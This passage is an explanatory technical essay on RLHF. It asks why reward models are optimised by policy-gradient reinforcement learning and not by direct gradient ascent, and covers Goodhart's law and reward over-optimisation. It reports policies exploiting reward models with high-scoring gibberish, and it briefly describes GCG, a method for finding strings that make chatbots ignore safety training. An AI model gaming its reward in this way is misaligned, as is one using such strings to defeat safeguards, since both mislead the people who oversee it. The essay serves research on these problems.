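# Why reinforcement learning rather than direct gradient ascent on a learned reward model

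## The reward model, the policy and the question

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its output. It suits tasks that people find hard to specify but easy to judge, such as writing a useful answer or a good summary. Annotators compare responses, and developers fit a second neural network, the reward model, to those comparisons. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that get high scores from the reward model. RLHF became widely known through ChatGPT and remains one of several stages in training chat models.

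The last step normally relies on reinforcement learning, a family of methods that improve behaviour through trial and error, guided by a numerical reward. These methods usually deal with an environment that nobody can differentiate, such as a game or a physical machine. In RLHF the reward comes from the developers' own neural network, so they can compute its derivatives exactly. They could use these derivatives for gradient ascent, but standard practice uses only the network's scores.

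### A language model as a policy

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. To generate a response $y$ to a prompt $x$, a program draws one token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The probability of the whole response is therefore a product:

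$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, $T$ is the length of the response, and $\theta$ is the model's weights. In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each action in each situation. A language model is a policy if we treat the prompt as the situation and the response as the action.

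*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues, 2019) set out the method in roughly the form that later work adopted. The team, at OpenAI, used a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. In their simplest tasks the policy continued a passage from a novel by 24 tokens, which allows roughly $10^{113}$ different continuations. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that much of classical reinforcement learning does not apply in this setting. Prompts come from a dataset, the response has no influence on the next prompt, and a single reward arrives for the response as a whole. The policy therefore makes one decision with an enormous number of options.

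### The reward model

A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns one number, $r_\phi(x, y)$, where $\phi$ are the model's weights. Developers usually build it from a language model. In the default design that Lambert describes, the network processes the prompt and response together, and a small added layer converts its internal representation at the last token into a score.

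Annotators do not supply these scores themselves. Ziegler and colleagues found in early experiments that people had trouble giving consistent absolute ratings, so they asked for choices between responses instead. Turning choices into scores requires an assumption about how the two relate, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model. It supposes that each response has a hidden strength, and that the chance of an annotator preferring one response to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

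$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

The response that the annotator preferred is $y_w$ and the one the annotator rejected is $y_l$. The logistic function $\sigma$ squeezes any difference into a probability between 0 and 1. Developers then choose the weights $\phi$ that make the recorded choices as probable as possible, which means minimising the Bradley-Terry loss:

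$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x, y_w, y_l) \sim \mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_w) - r_\phi(x, y_l)\big)\Big]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ denotes the average over the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ of comparisons. If the preferred response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.88 and the loss on that pair is 0.13. The loss is 0.69 if the scores are equal and 2.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points lower.

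The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score does not change it, and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself. Ziegler and colleagues fixed the scale by normalising scores to mean 0 and variance 1 on text from the original model. Their annotators chose the best of four responses, so their loss generalises the formula above from two responses to four.

Such a network is trained on finite, noisy data. Ziegler's team used about 5,000 comparisons for tasks of style and 60,000 for summarisation. When two of the authors labelled the same items, they picked the same response out of four about 60% of the time, against 25% by chance. The network's score is therefore a proxy reward, the quantity available to maximise during training. The true reward is what the people concerned would prefer, and *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) explains that reward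 models are trained because the true reward is inaccessible.

Annotators' judgments can differ from what developers want measured even before anyone trains a reward model. In the same 2019 experiments, annotators preferred the trained model's summaries of Reddit posts to the human-written reference summaries 96% of the time, though the model mostly copied whole sentences from the posts. The developers concluded that the annotators had not been judging the intended quality, and suspected that some were checking for copying because it was quick.

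### Expected reward and KL divergence

With a reward model in hand, the plainest objective is to raise the average score of the policy's responses:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\; y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big]$$

The expected proxy reward is the reward model's average score over prompts $x$ from a dataset and the responses $y$ that the policy generates for them.

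Most developers add a second term, which needs a measure of how far the policy has moved from where it started. The starting model, with its weights frozen, is the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The measure is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \sum_y \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

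With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, A and B, and the reference policy gives each a probability of 0.5. Training moves the policy to 0.9 for A and 0.1 for B. The divergence is then $0.9 \ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 \ln(0.1/0.5)$, or 0.37 nats. It would be 0 if the policy had not changed and 0.69 if the policy always produced A.

The divergence is larger when the policy starts producing something that the reference policy hardly ever produced. If B had a probability of 0.001 under the reference policy and training raised it to 0.5, the divergence would be 2.76 nats. The divergence is also asymmetric. Swapping the two distributions in the first example changes it from 0.37 to 0.51, which is why mathematicians avoid calling it a "distance", although practitioners often do.

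The sum over all possible texts is too large to compute, so training programs estimate it by sampling responses from the policy and averaging the logarithm of the ratio. Ziegler and colleagues aimed for 6 nats when they trained for descriptive writing and 10 nats for cheerful writing. At 10 nats, a typical response from the trained policy is about 22,000 times more probable under that policy than under the original model.

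The penalised objective subtracts the divergence from the reward, with a weight $\beta$ that the developers choose:

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x, y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The larger $\beta$ is, the closer the policy stays to its starting point and the less it changes to raise its score. According to Lambert, most RLHF implementations in 2026 still include such a term.

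In the usual pipeline, developers first fine-tune a pretrained model on example answers, and the result serves as both the initial policy and the reference policy. They sample responses from it, collect comparisons between them and train the reward model on those comparisons. In the last stage, the policy responds to new prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy's weights. The classic algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which restrains the size of each update. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning. Current recipes have more rounds and add reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check.

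### Why use only the scores?

A reward model is differentiable from end to end, so backpropagation, the procedure used to train neural networks, can compute how a small change in any part of the input would affect the score. In a network like Ziegler's, each token enters as a vector of 1,280 numbers, so the derivative for a 24-token continuation has 30,720 components. The sign of each component shows whether increasing or decreasing the corresponding number would raise the score.

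Standard training discards all of this. *REAL* (2026) describes the usual policy gradient, in which the reward is a single number that multiplies the update for each sampled response. The higher the reward, the stronger the push towards that response. The derivation assumes that the reward doesn't depend directly on the policy's weights, and it never uses the reward model's derivative, so a person could supply the rewards instead.

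It is tempting to describe the alternatives as reinforcement learning on one side and gradient ascent on the other. That description is wrong, because policy-gradient reinforcement learning is gradient ascent. Lambert writes its update as

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla_\theta J(\theta)$$

where $\alpha$ is the size of the step. The hill being climbed is the expected proxy reward, and the coordinates are the policy's weights. "Direct" gradient ascent differs in using the derivative of the reward model with respect to its input. Once the contrast is put this way, it breaks into three choices that a developer can make separately.

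A developer can hold the reward model fixed and adjust a single response until its score stops rising, but each new prompt then needs a new search. Using this method for every prompt would mean dropping the policy altogether. Training a policy changes weights that all prompts share, so the training carries over to new prompts, and the finished model can respond without using the reward model.

**Score-function or pathwise gradient.** A developer training a policy can estimate $\nabla_\theta J$ with a score-function or a pathwise gradient. Reinforcement learning uses the score-function gradient, which needs only sampled responses and their scores. The pathwise gradient requires differentiating through the reward model and the generated output to the policy's weights. Nel (2026) trained a language model with a pathwise method, GRADE, which replaces the discrete choice of each token with a smooth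 approximation.

The score-function estimate works with any reward. According to Ziegler and colleagues, much of the earlier reinforcement learning on text maximised BLEU or ROUGE, formulas that count the overlap between a generated text and a reference text and have no useful derivative. The technique was therefore already in use when learned, differentiable rewards arrived, which is probably part of the reason it remains common.

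Either kind of gradient can optimize an objective with or without the KL term. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) presents the term as an optional addition to policy-gradient training. Ziegler's team left it out when they used reinforcement learning to train a policy against a classifier of positive sentiment. The policy's mean score corresponded to a 99.97% chance of being positive, according to the classifier. But for one opening passage after another, the policy produced the same string of words, including "sound flowed instantly easily easily easily". Adding a bonus for varied output led to different gibberish with about the same score.

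The published samples are few and come from a single reward function, a classifier of product reviews that stood in for human judgement. Still, reinforcement learning found nonsense that scored well, even though it trained a whole policy and used only the classifier's scores, without access to its derivatives.

An accident in the same project shows that the reward and the penalty have separate effects. A programming error reversed the sign of the reward but left the policy close to natural language. Annotators had instructions to rate sexually explicit text very low, so overnight the model learned to produce it from any opening, however innocent. The penalty kept the text fluent but did not affect whether people would want to read it.

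### Two different reasons

The papers that people cite for the standard method give two reasons for it, and the reasons belong to different choices.

One reason given is that text is discrete. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Its review of the older pipeline explains why that pipeline needs reinforcement learning: "Due to the discrete nature of language generation, this objective is not differentiable". *Towards better dense rewards in Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2025) makes the point more broadly, saying that reinforcement learning can optimise measures that have no derivative.

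Taken literally, the sentence from 2023 overstates the difficulty. The expected reward is the sum, over all possible responses, of each response's probability times its score. The probabilities vary smoothly with the weights, so the sum does too. The discontinuity comes from sampling. A slight change in the weights shifts the probabilities slightly, but the sampled token either stays the same or jumps to another one, so the sampling step can't be differentiated. This is a good reason to prefer the score-function gradient to the pathwise one, and it would apply even if the reward model were flawless.

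The other reason concerns the reward model's reliability, which Ziegler and colleagues cited in explaining the KL penalty. They wrote that it "prevents the policy from moving too far from the range where r is valid". They had trained their reward model on comparisons of text by the original language model. As the policy changes, it produces text unlike anything in those comparisons, which then no longer support the scores. They also used the penalty to keep the output varied and, in the style tasks, to preserve coherence, which the annotators had not been asked to judge. *Response-Level Rewards Are All You Need for Online Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (2025) gives the penalty's main purpose as keeping the policy from drifting and so from over-optimising the reward.

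Rafailov and colleagues give both reasons in consecutive sentences. They say that the constraint keeps the model near the text on which the reward model is accurate, and that reinforcement learning is needed because generated text is discrete. The safeguard is the constraint, though someone who reads the two reasons as a single argument could mistake reinforcement learning for it. A method such as Nel's, which gets a gradient through generated text, weakens only the argument from discreteness, because a reward model that gives high scores to gibberish will do so whichever gradient the policy follows. The kind of gradient could still affect how quickly a policy starts to produce gibberish, which only experiments can settle.

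## Why maximising a fitted reward finds its errors

The Bradley-Terry loss uses only differences between scores, so annotators' choices provide information only about how much better one response is than another, and only for sampled responses that the annotators compared. The choices don't determine the overall level of the scores, which can shift by a different constant for each prompt without changing the loss.

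Even the differences are noisy. Lochab and Zhang (2025), in *Energy-Based Reward Models for Robust Language Model Alignment*, found that a reward model gave the higher score to the response the annotator had rejected in about 25% of its own training comparisons. Some of those cases will be careless or disputed labels and others will be mistakes by the network, but the 25% figure doesn't show how many there are of each.

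For responses unlike any in the comparisons, the data determine very little about the reward model's score. The score there depends on the network's architecture, its initial weights and whether the patterns it learned happen to carry over. The comparisons don't determine the model's slope either, meaning how the score changes when the input changes slightly. For example, adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but changes its slope by up to 10. Text leaves a lot of room for this kind of error because training never supplies inputs between tokens. In GPT-2, each token enters the network as one of about 50,000 fixed vectors. The comparisons constrain the scores at those vectors, but the slope depends on the scores of nearby inputs that correspond to no token.

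Small changes to ordinary text give some idea of how uneven reward models are. *reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) altered the text in RewardBench, a standard test of how often a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. The changes included paraphrasing, typing errors and quotation marks around both responses, none of which should alter the ranking. The accuracy of a reward model that the team had trained in the usual way fell from 93.6% to 78.3% on chat and from 86.6% to 65.9% on reasoning. Paraphrasing alone lowered accuracy by between 5 and 12 points, depending on the category.

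In the benchmark's mathematics problems, the correct solution always gave its answer in a LaTeX box and the wrong one always used a heading. Swapping the two formats could cut a reward model's accuracy from over 95% to 73%. Wu and colleagues designed these changes by hand, without fitting them to any particular reward model, and they expect targeted changes to lower accuracy further.

### Choosing among noisy scores

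Errors in a reward model don't always make optimisation harmful. Suppose a program has 1,000 candidate responses to a prompt, and their true rewards follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model gives each candidate a proxy reward, which is its true reward plus an independent error drawn from the same distribution. The program picks the candidate with the highest proxy reward.

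The proxy reward is the sum of two independent quantities, so its variance is 2 and its standard deviation is 1.41. The largest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal averages 3.24, which puts the winner's proxy reward at 3.24 × 1.41, or 4.58. To find how much of this is real, write $g$ for the true reward, $m$ for the proxy reward, and $\sigma_g^2$ and $\sigma_e^2$ for the variances of the true reward and the error. For normal distributions with mean 0,

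$$\mathbb{E}[g \mid m] = \frac{\sigma_g^2}{\sigma_g^2 + \sigma_e^2}\, m$$

Here the fraction is one half, so the winner's true reward averages 2.29. The other 2.29 is error, because the program selected for error as well as quality.

The score is badly inflated, but picking by score was still the right choice. A candidate chosen at random would have an average true reward of 0, and picking by true reward would give an average of 3.24. The winner's true reward also rises with more candidates, averaging 1.09 with 10, 1.77 with 100 and 2.72 with 10,000, although the gap between proxy and true reward widens at every step. Best-of-n sampling, in which a program draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward, behaves this way if the reward model's errors resemble independent normal noise.

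Decision analysts call this inflation the optimiser's curse. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that it arises even when every estimate is unbiased, because picking the highest estimate favours options whose errors happen to be positive. If three options are all worth zero and each estimate has a standard error of 1, the winning estimate averages 0.85. The average overestimate shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart. In Smith and Winkler's corrected figures, published in 2007, it falls to 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart, and the best option wins 73% and 98% of the time, respectively. The statistician Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate and doesn't mean that the decision was bad.

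Shrinking each score towards the average in proportion to its unreliability corrects the inflation. Halving all 1,000 scores would make the winner's score accurate on average, but it would not change the ranking, so the same candidate would still win.

Shrinking the scores changes which response is chosen only when some scores are less reliable than others. Suppose one response scores 5 with an error variance of 4, and another scores 4 with an error variance of 1. Their expected true rewards are 1 and 2, so the response with the lower score is the better choice. Reward models plausibly have this problem, since their scores should be least reliable for unusual responses. A search for the highest raw score will then favour responses whose scores are based on the least evidence.

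### Climbing beyond the data

The 1,000 candidates all came from one fixed distribution. An optimiser that can move away from its starting point faces a different problem. Let $x$ be some adjustable feature of a response, such as its level of detail, and let the true reward be $4x - x^2$. It rises until $x = 2$ and then falls. The developers have data only for $x$ between 0 and 1, where the curve is nearly straight, and they fit a straight line to it by least squares. The result is

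$$\hat r(x) = 3x + \tfrac{1}{6}$$

Between 0 and 1, the line's error is at most 1/6. Gradient ascent on it increases $x$ forever, because the line's slope is 3 everywhere.

| $x$ | Proxy reward (the line) | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.67 | 1.75 |
| 1 | 3.17 | 3 |
| 2 | 6.17 | 4 |
| 3 | 9.17 | 3 |
| 4 | 12.17 | 0 |
| 5 | 15.17 | −5 |

The line overstates the reward from about $x = 0.79$ onwards, but increasing $x$ still improves the response up to $x = 2$. Beyond that, every step makes the response worse, and by $x = 5$ it is far worse than at the start. The proxy reward rises at a constant rate throughout, so a developer watching it would see no change at $x = 2$. Even between $x = 0$ and $x = 1$, where the line is within 1/6 of the true reward, its slope is wrong by up to 1, because the true slope falls from 4 to 2.

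More data between 0 and 1 would not help, because this is already the best straight line for the whole interval. Data from elsewhere would help, since the best line for $x$ between 1.5 and 2.5 is flat and ascent on it would stop. Fitting a quadratic to the original data would recover the true curve, but only because the true curve in this example is quadratic.

Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, make the corresponding argument about RLHF. Developers choose the reward model's weights to fit responses from the initial policy, but after the first update, different weights would generally fit the new policy's responses better. Even unlimited comparisons of the initial policy's responses would not fix this unless the network could represent people's preferences exactly, so training might never reach the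 best policy.

They illustrate this with a small task in which the policy picks two numbers. The true reward is a bumpy surface, and the reward model is a network with only four hidden units. The reward model ranked pairs from the initial policy well, but its accuracy on the policy's current choices dropped quickly as training changed the policy. The true reward improved at first and then declined.

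### A gap or a fall

Both examples fit Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good one once people aim at it. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) separate four mechanisms behind it. In the regressional variant, the proxy equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for the proxy also selects for noise, as happens with the 1,000 candidates. They consider this unavoidable with any inexact measure. In the extremal variant, selection moves into a region where the old relationship between proxy and goal no longer holds. In one of their cases, which closely matches the straight-line example, someone fits a low-degree polynomial where the higher-order terms are small, and optimisation leads to where they are large.

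*Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the difference between the regressional and extremal variants to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation. It treats the regressional variant as the easiest to overcome, since Bayesian shrinkage corrects for it, and the extremal variant as harder to anticipate, because behaviour changes sharply as optimisation increases.

Manheim and Garrabrant's causal variant arises when someone intervenes on a feature that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of answer length. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to reward length, and selecting for its score then produces longer answers that are no better. Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial variant requires another agent with its own goals, which neither worked example includes.

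Over-optimising a proxy may leave the true reward lagging behind it or make the true reward fall. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls the law weak when over-optimising is useless for the true goal and strong when it is harmful. The paper proves that the outcome depends on how often very large errors occur. The harmless result for the 1,000 candidates therefore depended on assuming normally distributed errors, and selection from a fixed distribution isn't safe in general.

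A policy in training starts out choosing among its own samples, but each update changes what it samples, so it can gradually leave the region that the comparisons covered. How soon the reward model's errors matter depends partly on how probable the misjudged responses were at the start. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* compares two copies of a policy, one trained on the true reward and the other on a proxy that is wrong only about a set of responses $\mathcal{Z}$. The two policies never differ by more than $\epsilon$ in the probability they give to any set of responses, up to training time $T$, if

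$$\pi_{0}(\mathcal{Z}) \le \frac{2\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10B^2T}}$$

Here $\pi_0(\mathcal{Z})$ is the initial probability of producing one of the misjudged responses, $\Delta$ is the largest error on them, and $B$ is the length of the longest vector that represents a response. With $B = 1$, each additional unit of training time makes the condition about 22,000 times stricter, so the guarantee soon stops applying. The gibberish that scored well in the 2019 sentiment experiment must have been very improbable at first, but training still led the model to produce it.

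The proof covers a simplified policy with a single prompt and exact gradients. The protection comes from softmax, the function that turns the policy's raw outputs into probabilities, because it scales each response's contribution to the gradient by that response's probability. Failure to sample rare responses can't explain the protection, since the gradients are exact. Ascent on the straight line has no such scaling, and the slope is 3 at both $x = 0$ and $x = 5$. Any protection of this kind therefore comes from optimising a policy instead of a single output, and doesn't require the score-function estimate.

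### Accuracy away from the training data

Researchers can measure how accurate a reward model is on unfamiliar responses by counting how many pairs it ranks correctly. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin and colleagues trained five reward models on the same prompts but with different mixtures of responses. Some comparisons used responses from the policy they were about to train, a version of the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and the rest used existing responses by other models. They used ArmoRM, a publicly available reward model, as the gold reward model, a measurable stand-in for the true reward.

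| Reward function | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on other models' responses | Reward variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's responses only | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.630 |
| 75% from the policy | 65.6% | 73.2% | 0.616 |
| 50% from the policy | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.555 |
| 25% from the policy | 61.6% | 75.4% | 0.438 |
| Trained on other models' responses only | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.314 |
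| Gold reward, with differences compressed | 100% | 100% | 0.111 |
| Gold reward | 100% | 100% | 0.256 |

The reward model trained only on other models' responses correctly ranked 76.2% of pairs from those models but only 58.7% of pairs from the policy, where guessing would give 50%. The unfamiliar source probably explains only part of the drop. Two responses from the same small model are likely to be close in quality, and even the reward model trained entirely on pairs from the policy ranked only 66.0% of them correctly. By that comparison, about 7 of the 17.5 points come from training on other models' responses instead of the policy's. These measurements were also taken before the policy had changed at all, and training would move it further from both the other models' responses and its own original ones.

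Reward models also score about 20 points lower, on average, on *RewardBench 2* (2025), which uses newly collected human prompts, than on the original RewardBench. The new benchmark is also meant to be harder, so the drop reflects both unfamiliar prompts and added difficulty. The survey *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) notes that responses in open datasets often come from outdated or mismatched models, and calls generalisation to unseen prompts, responses and policies the central obstacle in reward modelling.

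How well a reward model copes with a change in its inputs depends on the kind of change as well as its size. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) compares ordinary reward models with implicit ones, which derive a score from a language model's own probabilities. The ordinary ones did better when the wording changed, but no better, and sometimes worse, when the subject matter changed. A reward model that copes well with new wording may therefore still be unreliable on new subjects, and vice versa.

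### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

A reward model's accuracy measures only whether the better response gets the higher score, so a margin of 0.001 counts as much as a margin of 1. Policy-gradient training also depends on the size of the margin. Suppose a policy gives two responses a probability of 0.5 each. If one reward model scores them 1 and 0, the derivative of the expected reward with respect to the better response's raw output is 0.5 × 0.5 × 1, or 0.25. If another scores them 0.51 and 0.49, the derivative is 0.005. Both models rank the pair correctly, but the first produces a gradient 50 times as large.

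Razin and colleagues capture this with the reward variance, the variance of the scores over responses sampled from the policy:

$$\mathrm{Var}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y, y' \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(r_\phi(x,y) - r_\phi(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

Reward variance is high when the reward model gives clearly different scores to the responses the policy is likely to produce. Multiplying all the scores by a constant greater than one would also raise it, so the researchers put every reward model on the same scale before comparing them.

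The time needed to raise the expected reward by a given amount is provably at least proportional to the variance, averaged over the training prompts, to the power of −1/3. If the variance is 1,000 times smaller, this lower bound is 10 times larger. The bound applies to raising the true reward as well as the proxy. When the variance is low, the gradient and the higher derivatives are small, so the gradient can't grow quickly once training begins.

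Training can therefore be arbitrarily slow even when the reward model ranks every pair of responses correctly. This happens if the scores are almost the same for all the responses the policy is likely to write and differ widely only for responses it hardly ever produces. A reward model that ranks nearly every pair wrongly can work better for a while if it scores one good response far above all the others. The best reward model also depends on the policy, because the same reward model may give clearly different scores to one policy's likely responses and nearly equal scores to another's.

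To test this, the researchers compressed the differences between the gold reward's scores without changing their order. Training the Pythia policy on this version raised the true reward much more slowly than training on the less accurate reward models. In the first couple of epochs, or passes through the prompts, training on a learned reward model even raised the true reward more than training on the original gold reward. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with an average of the two. These correlations come from six reward functions, the five trained reward models and the compressed gold reward. The researchers built the compressed reward to be accurate but slow to train on, so the negative correlation is not a general rule.

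The advantage of a high-variance proxy also has a limit. With enough training on a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall. In a second experiment with four public reward models, the one with the highest variance produced the largest rise in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and the true reward did not rise as much.

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* gives another reason why an imperfect proxy can help. In its simplest setting, the policy's raw output for a response grows in proportion to the response's probability times its advantage, the amount by which its reward exceeds the policy's current average. A mediocre response with a probability of 0.2 and an advantage of 0.1 grows at a rate of 0.02, while an excellent one with a probability of 0.001 and an advantage of 0.8 grows at only 0.0008. The policy can therefore keep producing mediocre responses for a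 long time, and a reward model that wrongly gives them low scores speeds up progress towards the excellent one. Accuracy measures that account for such differences usually predict the result of training better than ordinary accuracy does, though the correlation can still be weak.

The properties a reward model needs therefore depend on how developers use it. Best-of-n sampling uses only the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Policy-gradient training also depends on how much the scores of likely responses differ. A method that follows the reward model's derivative with respect to its input depends on that derivative being correct, which neither accuracy nor reward variance measures.

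## Gradient ascent on the output itself

The most literal way to use the reward model's derivative is to improve one response at a time, without a policy, by adjusting the numbers that represent its text to raise its score. Ordinary training instead adjusts the weights while holding the inputs fixed.

### From tokens to vectors and back

A program first replaces each token of the starting response with its embedding, the fixed vector that represents it in the network. It then treats these vectors, $e_1, \dots, e_T$, as free variables. Each step of ascent changes all of them together:

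$$e_t \leftarrow e_t + \eta\, \nabla_{e_t} r_\phi(x, e_1, \dots, e_T)$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size. After the last step, the program turns the result back into text by replacing each vector with the token whose embedding is nearest.

The first step already moves the vectors into the space between tokens, where the reward model had no training inputs. Suppose a response is a single token, an embedding is a single number, and the vocabulary has two tokens, at 0 and 1. The reward model correctly scores them 0 and 1, but between them its score could be almost anything, such as

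$$r(e) = e + 27e(1-e)^2$$

Ascent from the token at 0 climbs to $e = 0.35$, where the score is 4.3. The nearest token is still the one at 0, so the program returns the token it started with. It misses the better token even though the reward model ranks the two correctly. In a real model, rounding to the nearest token also shifts the vectors at every position at once, so the final text may have little in common with the vectors that scored well.

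Programmers have ways to reduce the problem. They can optimise a set of probabilities over the vocabulary, so that each position's input is a weighted average of real embeddings. The input still lies between tokens until one probability is close to 1. They can also keep real tokens throughout and use the derivative only to suggest replacements. If $E_v$ is the embedding of token $v$, the estimated gain from putting $v$ at position $t$ is

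$$\Delta r \approx (E_v - e_t) \cdot \nabla_{e_t} r_\phi$$

This estimate can be badly wrong. In the example, the slope at 0 is 28, so the formula predicts a gain of 28 from a swap that actually gains 1. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), a method for finding strings that get chatbots to ignore their safety training, therefore uses the estimate only to shortlist swaps. It then scores the resulting texts and keeps the best.

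### Gwern Branwen's case for it

The fullest argument for optimising text directly is in *GPT-2 Preference Learning for Music Generation*, the writer Gwern Branwen's account of trying to apply the method and code of Ziegler and colleagues to music. He had trained a small GPT-2 on folk tunes in ABC notation, which writes melodies as text. Between November 2019 and January 2020, he trained it further with PPO, against a reward model trained on his own preferences. Over about 23 rounds of training and rating, he compared some 7,400 pairs of tunes, which took more than 40 hours of listening. In a final blind test, he preferred the PPO model's tunes to the original model's in only 93 of 210 pairs.

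As the ratings accumulated, PPO runs on his two graphics cards grew to take up to a day, and run after run collapsed into a repetitive tune, often a single repeated note. He had loosened the KL penalty because it seemed to prevent exploration, raising the target from 6 nats to 25. Restoring the penalty made the collapse sudden instead of gradual but didn't stop it. Each collapse gave him a few bad tunes to label, and after retraining the reward model he had to wait another day for the next collapse, which was often only slightly different.

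Branwen concluded that PPO was the wrong tool. Unlike a person, a reward model has a derivative, and he thought it wasteful to build a differentiable model of a person and then treat it as a black box. PPO also doesn't encourage variety. If one string always gets the maximum reward, a policy that produces only that string is optimal. The reward model scores each response separately, so it can't penalise a policy for repeating itself across responses. Gradient ascent also works on the whole sequence at once and can revise the opening to suit the ending, whereas a policy writes from left to right.

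His proposed procedure starts with a collection of random or existing pieces. A program improves each piece by ascent until it reaches a step limit or the collection's average score passes the previous collection's. People then rate the results, and the reward model trains on the new ratings. If ascent is too slow for everyday use, ordinary next-token training on the improved pieces can produce a model that writes similar ones directly. This model is a policy, but it learns by imitation instead of reinforcement learning.

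He expected the largest practical benefit to be finding errors. Eleven searches from different random starting points would probably find several kinds of high-scoring bad tune, whereas a PPO run found one.

Branwen acknowledged that ascent might exploit the reward model just as PPO had, and that the best embedding might not convert back into sensible symbols. Attempts to visualise what the text models BERT and T5 respond to had run into the second problem. They needed an added autoencoder, which compresses text into a smoother space, and even then ascent could fail to get from one token to another. But he pointed to a 2023 experiment with a small GPT that seemed to work, using a smooth approximation to choosing tokens. He also cited PPLM, a method from Uber that follows two gradients. One comes from a network that scores a property such as positivity, and the other comes from GPT-2 and keeps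 the text sensible, a restraint that ascent on the reward alone lacks.

His diagnosis weakens the case against PPO. He thought the root cause was probably that the reward model hadn't learned his taste, because he had too few ratings and each one compared two completely different tunes. Gradient ascent would have relied on the same poor reward model. Ziegler's annotators compared continuations of the same opening, so each choice was more informative. He also used PPO batches of 18 samples, while OpenAI used 512, so some of the instability may have come from his settings.

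In an online discussion of OpenAI's summarisation work in 2020, Branwen again recommended gradient ascent on the reward model. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that the idea had occasionally come up at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, but that he didn't think anyone had pursued it. He asked for examples that used human feedback, real or simulated, and Branwen knew of none.

### Evidence from engineering design

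Engineers have tested the same idea on problems without language, in offline model-based optimisation. They fit a network to a fixed set of past designs and their measured results, then use it to look for a better design without running new experiments. Many designs are lists of real numbers, such as the sizes and positions of a robot's limbs, so they need no rounding and the only difficulty is the network's errors.

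Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, start from the observation that working designs occupy a thin region of a large space. Wherever the fitted model overestimates designs outside that region, ascent will go there. Their method, COMs, keeps ordinary gradient ascent but changes how the model learns. During training, a program repeatedly runs 50 steps of ascent from real designs to see where the current model would lead. It then lowers the model's predictions at the designs it reached. With $z$ for a design, $v$ for its measured value and $\hat f_\phi$ for the fitted model, the training loss is

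$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(z,v)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\big(\hat f_\phi(z) - v\big)^2\Big] + \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mu}\big[\hat f_\phi(z)\big] - \mathbb{E}_{z\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\hat f_\phi(z)\big]\Big)$$

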